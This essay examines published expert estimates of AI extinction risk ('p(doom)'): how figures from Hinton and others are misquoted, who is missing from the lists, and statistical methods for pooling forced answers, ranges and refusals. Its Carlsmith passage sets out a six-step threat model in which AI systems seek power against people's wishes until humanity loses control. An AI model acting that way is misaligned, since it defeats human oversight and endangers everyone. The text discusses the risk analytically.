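Hinton caused some of this variation by using the same range for an existential threat and for a takeover. Editors and compilers caused the rest. None of the four articles mentions that he had adjusted the range for other people's opinions. If Anyone Builds It correctly presents the higher figure as his personal estimate, but ends the quotation just before he explains why he doesn't usually give it. PauseAI's note is about good outcomes, and an even chance of a good outcome is not a 50% chance of extinction, because people could survive many of the bad outcomes.

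In October 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific and only wanted to point to a serious risk. He compared it to hearing that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, which would keep anyone from getting on. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported that he also said nobody knows how serious the risk is. On this account, "10%" means roughly "likely enough to act on", and it would be a mistake to calculate much from it.

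But he does think some numbers are better than others. In September he had told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a reasonable guess and that 1% would be silly, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). His statements fit a vague belief whose lower end is somewhere above 1%. That is more informative than "between naught and 100 percent", but much less precise than the range of 10% to 20% makes it look.

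### Who is missing from the lists

The *If Anyone Builds It* collection quotes only people who signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Every personal probability in the collection is 5% or higher, as one would expect from that group. AI Impacts' list covers people who work on AI safety, though it includes one estimate of 0.05%, from James Fodor. An average of either list would reflect the views of people already worried about AI.

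People who answer in words are harder to rank. Yann LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is, and PauseAI places him near the bottom of its list on that basis. He has also said it is less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which sets a much higher ceiling on his probability, since most people would consider nuclear war far more likely than a deadly asteroid. Turning either comparison into a percentage requires an estimate of the risk from asteroids or nuclear war, which LeCun did not give.

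If most of the people missing from a list are as unworried as LeCun, the list makes experts look more worried than they are. But others may be missing because they don't want to reveal how worried they are. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the media but express fear in private. If he is right, some of the experts who avoid giving a number would give a high one. In one documented case, Hinton reported less worry in public than he felt, preferring to give 10% to 20% rather than his own higher figure.

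An invented example shows how much refusals could affect the median. Suppose seven people give 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%, for a median of 20%, and four others refuse to answer. Including those four would lower the median to 10% if they all privately think the risk is below 1%, or raise it to 50% if they all think it is 50%.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The survey median of 5% is lower than most figures on these lists, which suggests that the lists overstate how worried AI researchers are in general. However, the survey covered a different population and used different questions, and most people invited did not take part, so the comparison can't show how the famous refusers would answer.

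Some people who compile risk estimates try to preserve more of what experts mean. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, sorts people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work. It shows ranges where people gave them and marks those who lead or co-founded companies that build the most advanced systems. Readers can see that two people with similar numbers have different reasons. But it relies on published estimates, so it cannot include a probability for anyone who refuses to give one.

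### One person's doubt or several people's opinions

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This forecast is about timing and does not estimate danger. The update's several authors have their own forecasts, so the range most likely runs from the least confident author's figure to the most confident author's. A reader who sees only "35–65%" could easily conclude that the whole team is unsure where in that range the chance lies.

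The same published range, 35% to 65%, can result from disagreement or from vague beliefs. Four authors who give 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% disagree, and each may have an exact belief. Four other people might all say "somewhere from 35% to 65%", in which case their beliefs are vague and they may not disagree at all.

The two kinds of range also change for different reasons. If the author who gave 35% left the team, the range across authors would become 45–65%, though nobody had learned anything about AI. Adding authors could only widen it or leave it unchanged. One person's range should narrow when they find evidence that settles some of their doubts. Someone who treats a range across people as uncertainty about the technology may therefore wait for research to narrow it, when the authors need to find out why they disagree.

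### The public reaction of September 2026

Coxon's resignation post, which accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views on X. Hubinger publicly supported him and added his own risk figure of over 10%. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communication blunder or a deliberate use of fear to market Anthropic, which was weeks away from going public.

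It quickly became unclear who had given the figure. On *Newsnight*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, responded to Hinton's broad agreement with it by saying "Wow" and "My goodness". 凤凰网's report of the interview attributes the probability of more than 10% to Coxon, whereas Axios attributes it to Hubinger.

Axios suggested that AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. To the public, it sounds as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. An engineer could base such a figure on tests and accident records, but Hubinger had nothing comparable.

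Public alarm is reasonable if experts can't rule out a 10% chance that everyone dies, even if the 10% is a guess. *If Anyone Builds It* presents the insiders' attitude as stranger than the public's. It complains that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures like baseball cards, and argues that even 5% would be far more than enough reason to shut down the field.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions were hurtful. Days earlier he had told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. His zero had no scientific method behind it either. The two numbers also do not directly conflict, since Huang's covers about four years and Hinton's covers decades.

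The argument reached Congress within days. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was already arranging a briefing for senators. On 16 September, Hinton addressed an AI briefing for senators at the Capitol (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). It is hard to tell how much the percentage contributed, because Coxon's accusations would have attracted attention without it and view counts do not show how many people changed their minds.

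### Whether to ask for p(doom) at all

Yudkowsky, who argued in 2008 against putting numbers on gut feelings, later objected to asking people for their p(doom). He would rather people asked each other what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. The answer would show how someone thinks the danger works. A person who says "better testing" and a person who says "a worldwide ban" understand the problem differently, even if both put the chance of extinction at 30%.

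His question has problems too. It doesn't specify whether the policy is for one government, a treaty or the companies, and several partial measures might work together where none would be enough alone. "Prevent" also implies an unstated probability, because a policy might cut the risk to 10% or to 1%, and people will disagree about which is good enough.

*If Anyone Builds It* objects more specifically to a single p(doom). One person may give a high figure because they think catastrophe is unavoidable, and another because they think the world could avoid it but won't. If everyone assumes that high figures mean catastrophe is unavoidable, people may stop trying to prevent a disaster they could have prevented. Asking experts for one probability with a strong international response and another without one would separate the two views, as Gleave's three estimates do.

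Others object that a number distracts from the argument. One writer on AI risk leaves figures out of posts because, in their experience, about half the comments would be only about the figure. Two people who both say 30% may also assume they agree and never discover that one means extinction and the other means a takeover that most people survive.

Defenders of asking for a figure reply that it would be odd to argue at length about the risk of an AI takeover and never say how likely one is. Experts who withhold a number still have an opinion about the risk. In 2022 Yudkowsky himself wrote as though artificial general intelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and AI Impacts recorded this as a probability of about 1. Someone who heard only his preferred policy might not realise that he thought catastrophe much more likely than a person who supports the same policy as a precaution does.

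The best evidence for the defenders comes from people who publish the steps behind their number. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that plan and act strategically. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
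2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause very large harm (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

*0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 5%*

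Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, used the same six steps and arrived at 77%, which requires an average probability of about 96% per step. Much of the gap must therefore come from Carlsmith's third and fifth steps, which he put at 40% each, so he and Soares can argue about those steps. If they had exchanged only their final figures of 5% and 77%, they would have known that they disagreed but not where. If both had refused to give numbers, they might not have known how large the disagreement was.

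## How to combine forced answers, ranges and refusals

Suppose a researcher asks ten experts for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Six give single percentages: 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Two give ranges, 1–30% and 5–60%, and two refuse to answer. The easiest figure to publish is the average of the six single percentages, 14.7%, but it leaves out the other four experts, whose views may differ.

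It is safer to start with what the answers imply on their own and then add assumptions one at a time. The first result will be a wide range, which narrows as the assumptions get stronger. Readers can stop at the last range whose assumptions they believe.

### Recording the answers

The researcher should record the exact question and response format with each answer, and whether the expert volunteered the number, gave it after a second request or entered it because the form required one. If an expert answered 50% but wrote "no idea" in the comment box, someone who later saw a spreadsheet with only the 50% would not know about the comment.

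Ranges should stay as two numbers at this stage, because converting one to a single number makes the expert's answer depend on the method used. The midpoint of 1–30% is 15.5%, almost three times its geometric mean of about 5.5%.

Refusals belong in the file too, along with any reason the expert gave, because the reason affects what an analyst can assume about the missing number.

Questions about dates need a "never" option. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that asked when high-level machine intelligence would exist and let people choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". A median can include "never" by treating it as later than every date, but a mean can't include it. If five people answer 2030, 2040, 2060, never and never, the median is 2060. The survey's median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and its mean was 2081, because answers could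 be thousands of years later than the median but not thousands of years earlier.

### Bounds for the ten experts

Leave the two refusers out for a moment. The mean is lowest if both experts with ranges believe the bottom of their range, and highest if both believe the top:

*(1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 50 + 1 + 5) / 8 = 11.75%*

*(1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 50 + 30 + 60) / 8 = 22.25%*

The analyst sorts the same two sets of numbers to find the medians. The middle two answers are both 5% in the set that uses the bottoms of the ranges, so the median is 5%. They are 10% and 20% in the set that uses the tops, so the median is 15%.

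The two refusers could believe anything from 0% to 100%. Assigning both of them 0% gives a mean of 9.4% and a median of 3.5%, while assigning both 100% raises the mean to 37.8% and the median to 25%.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*, apply the same reasoning to people who don't answer pollsters. It rests on a simple identity:

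*overall average = share who answer × their average + share who don't × the average of those who don't*

The survey gives every term on the right side of the equation except the last. If that term could be anything from 0% to 100%, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the mean equals the share of experts who didn't answer. Two of the ten experts refused, so refusals alone add 20 percentage points to the gap.

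Most polls have far more missing answers. In the summer of 2024, a New York Times and Siena College poll called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532 of them, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. If the pollster assumes nothing about the people who did not respond, the best estimate is 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. If it assumes that between 30% and 70% of them preferred Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If it instead assumes that support for Trump was zero to ten points lower among them than among respondents, the estimate is 49.5%, give or take 5.1 points, so a fairly mild assumption is enough to remove Trump's lead.

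Pollsters usually deal with non-response by weighting the answers so that each group, such as an age group or sex, counts in proportion to its size. Dominitz and Manski show that weighting does not narrow the bounds unless the pollster also assumes something about the non-respondents within each group. Anyone who reweights a survey of AI researchers by country or seniority likewise assumes that the non-respondents in each group resemble those who answered.

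### Adding assumptions one at a time

The table shows what different assumptions about the two refusers do to the results for all ten experts.

| Assumption about the refusers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4–37.8% | 3.5–25% |
| Both are between 1% and 60%, like everyone else | 9.6–29.8% | 3.5–25% |
| Both think the risk is at most 1% | 9.4–18% | 3.5–7.5% |
| Both think the risk is at least 50% | 19.4–37.8% | 7.5–25% |
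| Their views are spread out like those of the other eight | 11.75–22.25% | 5–15% |

Ruling out extreme views lowers the upper bound on the mean by eight points but does not change the median. The reason for refusing matters much more. The median is at most 7.5% if the refusers are dismissive, as Yann LeCun is, and at least 7.5% if they are privately frightened, like the executives Jacob Coxon described.

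To get a single figure, the analyst must also pick a point in each range. If the refusers resemble the other eight, midpoints give a mean of 17% and a median of 12.75%, while geometric means give a mean of about 13.9% and a median of about 7.7%. Using geometric means instead of midpoints therefore lowers the median by two fifths, even though the experts' answers are the same.

If the analyst takes the comment "no idea" seriously and treats the 50% as a "don't know", there are five percentages, two ranges and three people without a usable number. Leaving those three out lowers the mean to between 6.3% and 18.3% and the median to between 5% and 10%. But if their probabilities could be anything from 0% to 100%, the mean lies between 4.4% and 42.8% and the median between 1.5% and 25%.

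Deleting the 50% makes the group look less worried and more in agreement. Treating it as missing makes the result less certain, but it is the honest way to handle a "don't know", because the expert has not said that the risk is low.

### How much could missing answers change the AI Impacts survey?

Bounds can be quite narrow when few people skip. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, calculated a bound for the survey's median extinction risk of 5%. Grace assumed the worst case, in which the 5% of people who dropped out were the least concerned of all, and the least concerned 5% of those remaining skipped an extinction question.

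Of 100 people ranked from least to most concerned, the median person is about 50th. If the five least concerned leave, that person is about 45th out of 95, or close to the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers. If the least concerned 5% of those remaining also skip the question, the true median moves to about the 45th percentile. The true medians for the two types of extinction question would therefore be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, and the answer at both is still 5%.

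The mean is less robust to missing answers. For the version of the question with no time limit, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) gives AI Impacts' mean as 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. If a tenth of the whole group had not answered, the group's mean could be anywhere from 14.6% to 24.6%.

Grace's bound covers only people who started the survey, and about 85% of those invited did not. If we assume nothing about how they would have answered, the median for everyone invited could be any value, and the mean could be anywhere from 2.4% to 87.4%.

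A moderate assumption narrows this a lot. According to AI Impacts, a tiny informal poll suggested that something like 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, though Grace doubts that the share is so high. Suppose it is, that all of these people are less concerned than everyone else, and that the other non-respondents resemble those who took part. Out of 100 people invited, 8.5 would be at the bottom, and the true median would be at this percentile of the recorded answers:

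*(50 − 8.5) / 91.5 ≈ 45%*

That is the lower of the two percentiles Grace checked, so the median would again be 5%. Combining this assumption with Grace's worst case would put the median at about the 40th percentile, where it would still be 5% if enough people typed exactly 5%.

The researchers who did not respond could also be more worried than those who did. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who responded gave higher median estimates of risk.

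### Mean, median or odds

Once the analyst has a set of single numbers, there are three common ways to pool them. The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The median is the middle one. The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability *p* into odds, so that 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. It then multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* experts and turns the result back into a probability:

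*odds = p / (1 − p)*

*pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)*

*pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)*

The next table applies all three to the six experts who gave single percentages, then changes one thing at a time.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% | 14.7% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Lowest answer is 0.01% instead of 1% | 14.5% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
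| Lowest answer is 0% | 14.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Highest answer is 99% instead of 50% | 22.8% | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Highest answer is 100% | 23.0% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Both refusers give in and type 50% | 23.5% | 15% | 13.3% |

The arithmetic mean is almost the same whether one expert says 1% or 0.01%, but a single high answer raises it a lot. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low answers as well as high ones, which is useful if the expert who says 0.01% really knows something. But if one person types 0% in protest, the result is 0% whatever the others say, and if another person types 100%, the result is undefined. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, but forced answers can still shift it. Adding two answers of 50%, for example, can double it.

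Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds on the AI Impacts timeline data because many respondents had given probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. Analysts can cap extreme answers, for instance by counting everything below 1% as 1%, but the choice of cap then largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that capping answers at roughly 10% and 90% gave about the same result as the arithmetic mean, so an analyst who uses the arithmetic mean on such data is treating a 1% answer almost like a 10% answer.

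The result of the geometric method also depends on how the question divides the possible outcomes. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two forecasters who both see a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain a one-sixth chance and light rain a one-third chance, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling their forecasts for "rain" and "no rain" gives a 50% chance of no rain. Pooling their forecasts for "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain" gives about 51.5%, although both forecasters said 50%. Splitting "catastrophe" into extinction and collapse could shift a geometrically pooled AI forecast in the same way, but it can't shift one pooled with the arithmetic mean.

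The choice of method for combining forecasts matters less on ordinary questions. For 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the Brier scores were 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Metaculus forecasters choose their questions and get feedback, so these scores are weak evidence about how to combine forced answers on extinction.

When a group includes reluctant experts, the median is probably the best headline figure, because a few protest answers can't move it far. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should also look at the mean. If each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability, and using the median would discard most of the warning from the expert who said 50%.

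### Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%

All three methods share a limitation. Satopää points out in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that common averages always stay between the lowest and highest forecasts. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each then forecasts 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence would reach 9 to 1, or 90%, but any average of the two forecasts is 75%.

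Some forecasters therefore "extremize" the pooled forecast by raising its odds to a power *d* greater than 1, which moves it away from 50%. In the example, *d* = 2 changes the odds from 3 to 1 (75%) to 9 to 1 (90%).

Extremizing can also correct compression toward the middle. *Extremizing with the logistic model* assumes that the log odds people report are a fixed fraction of the log odds their evidence supports, so dividing by that fraction recovers the right value. If the fraction is 0.58, the extremizing factor *d* is about 1.73, close to a factor that Neyman and Roughgarden derived in 2021 by a different argument. Because of their result, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tentatively recommends extremizing by default. Its author had previously worried that extremizing only seemed to work because people had tuned the factor to fit past data.

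Applying this factor to the six experts' pooled forecast lowers it from 7.6% to 1.3%. That is a very large change to base on a factor nobody has measured for these experts.

It would add error if the experts were already overconfident. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) reports that many studies have found both single probabilities and ranges to be mostly overconfident. When overconfident experts give a forecast of 7.6%, it is more likely to need raising than lowering.

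Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction when the experts started far from 50%. Suppose two experts start with a 1% chance of catastrophe and each finds separate evidence that triples the odds. Each now says 2.9%, and their combined evidence supports 8.3%. Extremizing with *d* = 1.73 lowers the pooled forecast to 0.2%, because it moves the forecast further from 50% when the correct adjustment would move it further from the experts' starting point of 1%.

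Even if compression is the only problem, a single factor *d* may not correct every answer. In the compression model described earlier, with a default of 50%, a belief of 2% came out as 11.6% and a belief of 40% as 42%. Undoing the first error takes a *d* of about 1.9, and undoing the second takes about 1.3. An answer of exactly 50% stays at 50% whatever the factor.

This makes the order of the steps important. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* compares models that correct each forecast before averaging with models that correct the average. For the six experts, extremizing each answer with *d* = 1.73 and then taking the arithmetic mean gives 10.2%, because extremizing leaves the 50% answer unchanged. Taking the mean first and then extremizing it gives 4.5%.

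An analyst who wants to extremize needs a record of resolved forecasts from the same people, or very similar ones, on events about as rare as the one being forecast. On the Metaculus questions, extremizing the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 2.5 improved its Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115. It worsened another score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, from 0.370 to 0.386. When there is no record, as for extinction, it is better to publish the forecast unadjusted.

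### Pooling ranges

An analyst can combine the ranges from the two experts who gave 1–30% and 5–60% in at least two sensible ways. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 3–45%, which bounds the average of the two experts' beliefs. Taking the lowest and highest ends gives 1–60%, which covers everything either expert considers possible. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a version of the second method for experts with exact beliefs, in which 20% and 40% become a group opinion of 20–40%. The group range includes everyone's view, but it can never get narrower as more experts are added.

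Most of the evidence on which method works best concerns ranges for quantities. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed the ranges that 33 bank traders and 62 students gave for quantities such as the length of the river Orinoco. Participants were supposed to be 90% sure of each range, but individual ranges contained the truth only 33% of the time on general knowledge and 22% of the time on economics and finance.

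Park and Budescu combined the ranges of randomly formed groups in several ways:

- Averaging the ends, or taking their medians, helped only modestly and left the groups far short of 90%.
- Using the lowest and highest ends soon captured the truth almost every time, but the ranges became too wide to be informative.
- A compromise worked best. It took the lower end that a quarter of the group went below and the upper end that a quarter went above, and groups of four were enough for most of the benefit.

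In a second data set, where people gave ranges they were meant to be 80% sure of, the compromise range for groups of eight contained the truth 81.5% of the time.

The best method for combining ranges was different when people were better calibrated. In stock-price forecasts by 63 business students, individual 90% ranges contained the truth 82% of the time. The compromise method made the combined ranges too wide, and taking the median of the low ends and the median of the high ends did best. The best method therefore depends on how overconfident the group is, which an analyst can learn only from questions with known answers.

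Experts' ranges for rivers are too narrow, but widening their ranges for the probability of extinction for that reason would be a guess, because a single outcome can't show that a probability range was too narrow. For the ten experts, the analyst can use the ends of their ranges as given and report the resulting bounds on the mean and median.

### Combining dates, curves and wordings

Timeline forecasts need more processing because the analyst has to turn each respondent's three answers into a curve before pooling. The original analysis of the AI Impacts survey used a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so generally can't match all three answers. Adamczewski found that it often matched two and missed the third. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

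Part of the problem was that, when fitting curves to the responses, the original analysis treated an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, although moving from 99% to 94% makes it six times as likely that the event will not happen. Adamczewski replaced the curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This barely changed the combined forecast, even though the old method had fitted more than 15% of the responses extremely badly.

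The choice between the mean and the median mattered more. Adamczewski also merged the questions about all tasks and all occupations, giving each equal weight, because he considers them two wordings of nearly the same question. The table compares his combined result with the original results.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all tasks (mean) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
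| Original, all occupations (mean) | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both together (median) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined forecast reaches 80% earlier than either of the forecasts it combines. The switch from the mean to the median can explain this, but merging the wordings can't. The median reaches 80% once half of the respondents do, while the mean can't reach 80% if a quarter of them stay near zero. For the occupation question, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so the median is a middle position that few people hold. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement here, and chose it partly because it gives the same answer whether one pools years or probabilities.

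Merging the two wordings makes it harder to cite only the task forecast. He found seven academic articles that cited either forecast, and six of them cited only that one. But weighting the wordings equally is arbitrary, and a reader who thinks one is clearer should be able to see its forecast separately.

Analysts can avoid fitting curves if they accept less precise answers. Almuzara, Crump and colleagues, in *Learning from survey density forecasts*, propose using the probabilities each respondent gave to calculate bounds on that person's median and other summary figures. For example, the median answers on the fixed-years form put the chance of automating all tasks at 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. For a respondent who gave those answers, the chance reaches 25% between 10 and 20 years from the survey. It reaches 80% after more than 40 years, with no upper limit, so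 any exact date for 80% comes from the curve.

### Dropping, down-weighting or adjusting

Some analysts will want to adjust for forced answers before pooling. The table shows how the main options affect the arithmetic mean of the six percentages if the 50% answer was forced.

| Treatment of the 50% | Mean | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 14.7% | Forced answers are about as informative as others |
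| Count it half as much | 11.5% | Forced answers are less accurate, and by how much |
| Drop it | 7.6% | The expert had no view, and people like that would not differ from the rest |
| Replace it with 25–75% | 10.5–18.8% | The expert's other answers are equally coarse |

Dropping answers has the strictest requirements and often the weakest support. In the dementia survey, people who said 50% were no vaguer than people who gave other numbers, so a comment such as "no idea" is a better reason to delete an answer than the number itself. Analysts should write down the rule before seeing the results, because otherwise they may choose whichever of 7.6% and 14.7% they prefer.

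Down-weighting needs some measure of who knows more. Ratings of how hard people found a question are cheap to collect, and they helped in the experiments on crowds that choose their questions. Track records are better when they exist. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. Say that one thought it 80% likely and the other 20%, and they then learn that it won. If their weights were equal before, the rule the book gives for updating a weighted average raises the first person's weight to

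*(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%*

The same rule would give more weight to AI experts who expected the progress that has since happened. But short-range accuracy may be only weakly related to forecasts of extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-range forecasts from its 2022 tournament, it found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy so far and their long-range risk estimates. If reluctant people hold different views from the rest of the group, giving them less weight also makes the result less representative, even if their numbers are noisier.

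Adjusting an answer requires knowing which way it is wrong. Rounding is the easiest error to handle. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations in the Health and Retirement Study* uses a person's answers to other questions to infer how coarsely they round, then replaces each answer with the interval it could stand for. Suppose the ten experts' other answers suggest that 1% and 2% are accurate to within half a point, 5% means 2.5–7.5%, 10% means 5–15%, 20% means 15–25% and 50% means 45–55%. Excluding the experts who refused, the mean then lies between 9.4% and 24.6%, and the median between 3.75% and 20%. These bounds are wider than before, but they don't require guessing the direction of the error.

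A survey can also collect the evidence directly by letting only a random half of the respondents skip the question. The formula given earlier for such experiments then gives the average forced answer of the people who would have skipped. An average close to 50% may mean that they are typing 50 because they have no view, but if the average is close to 1%, dropping them would remove a real opinion.

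### What a published figure should disclose

Readers need the exact question because describing it slightly differently can change what a figure means. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported a predicted share of votes as a 23% chance.

Readers also need to know who answered and when. In its 2026 timelines update, the Forecasting Research Institute reports each group separately. It asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median year by which respondents gave this an even chance was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Pooling the groups would hide the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks on which AI succeeded 80% of the time took humans about an hour and a half. METR added a new Anthropic model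 to the benchmark on 8 May, towards the end of the survey period, so people who answered after that could have known its result, unlike those who answered earlier.

Reports should show the spread of individual answers beside the pooled figure. A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show this spread, because with thousands of respondents it is narrow even when they disagree completely. Adamczewski suspects that some casual readers of the AI Impacts charts mistook it for the range of expert opinion. He recommends showing the middle half of the answers, which for automation by 2103 runs from a 25% to a 100% chance.

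A publishable summary for the ten experts could be short: "We asked ten experts for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Six gave percentages (1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50), two gave ranges (1–30% and 5–60%) and two declined. The expert who answered 50% used a form that required a number, and added 'no idea'. If the two who declined think like the others, the median is between 5% and 15%. If they could believe anything, it is between 3.5% and 25%." A newspaper might still print only one of these numbers, but readers could use the summary to check it.
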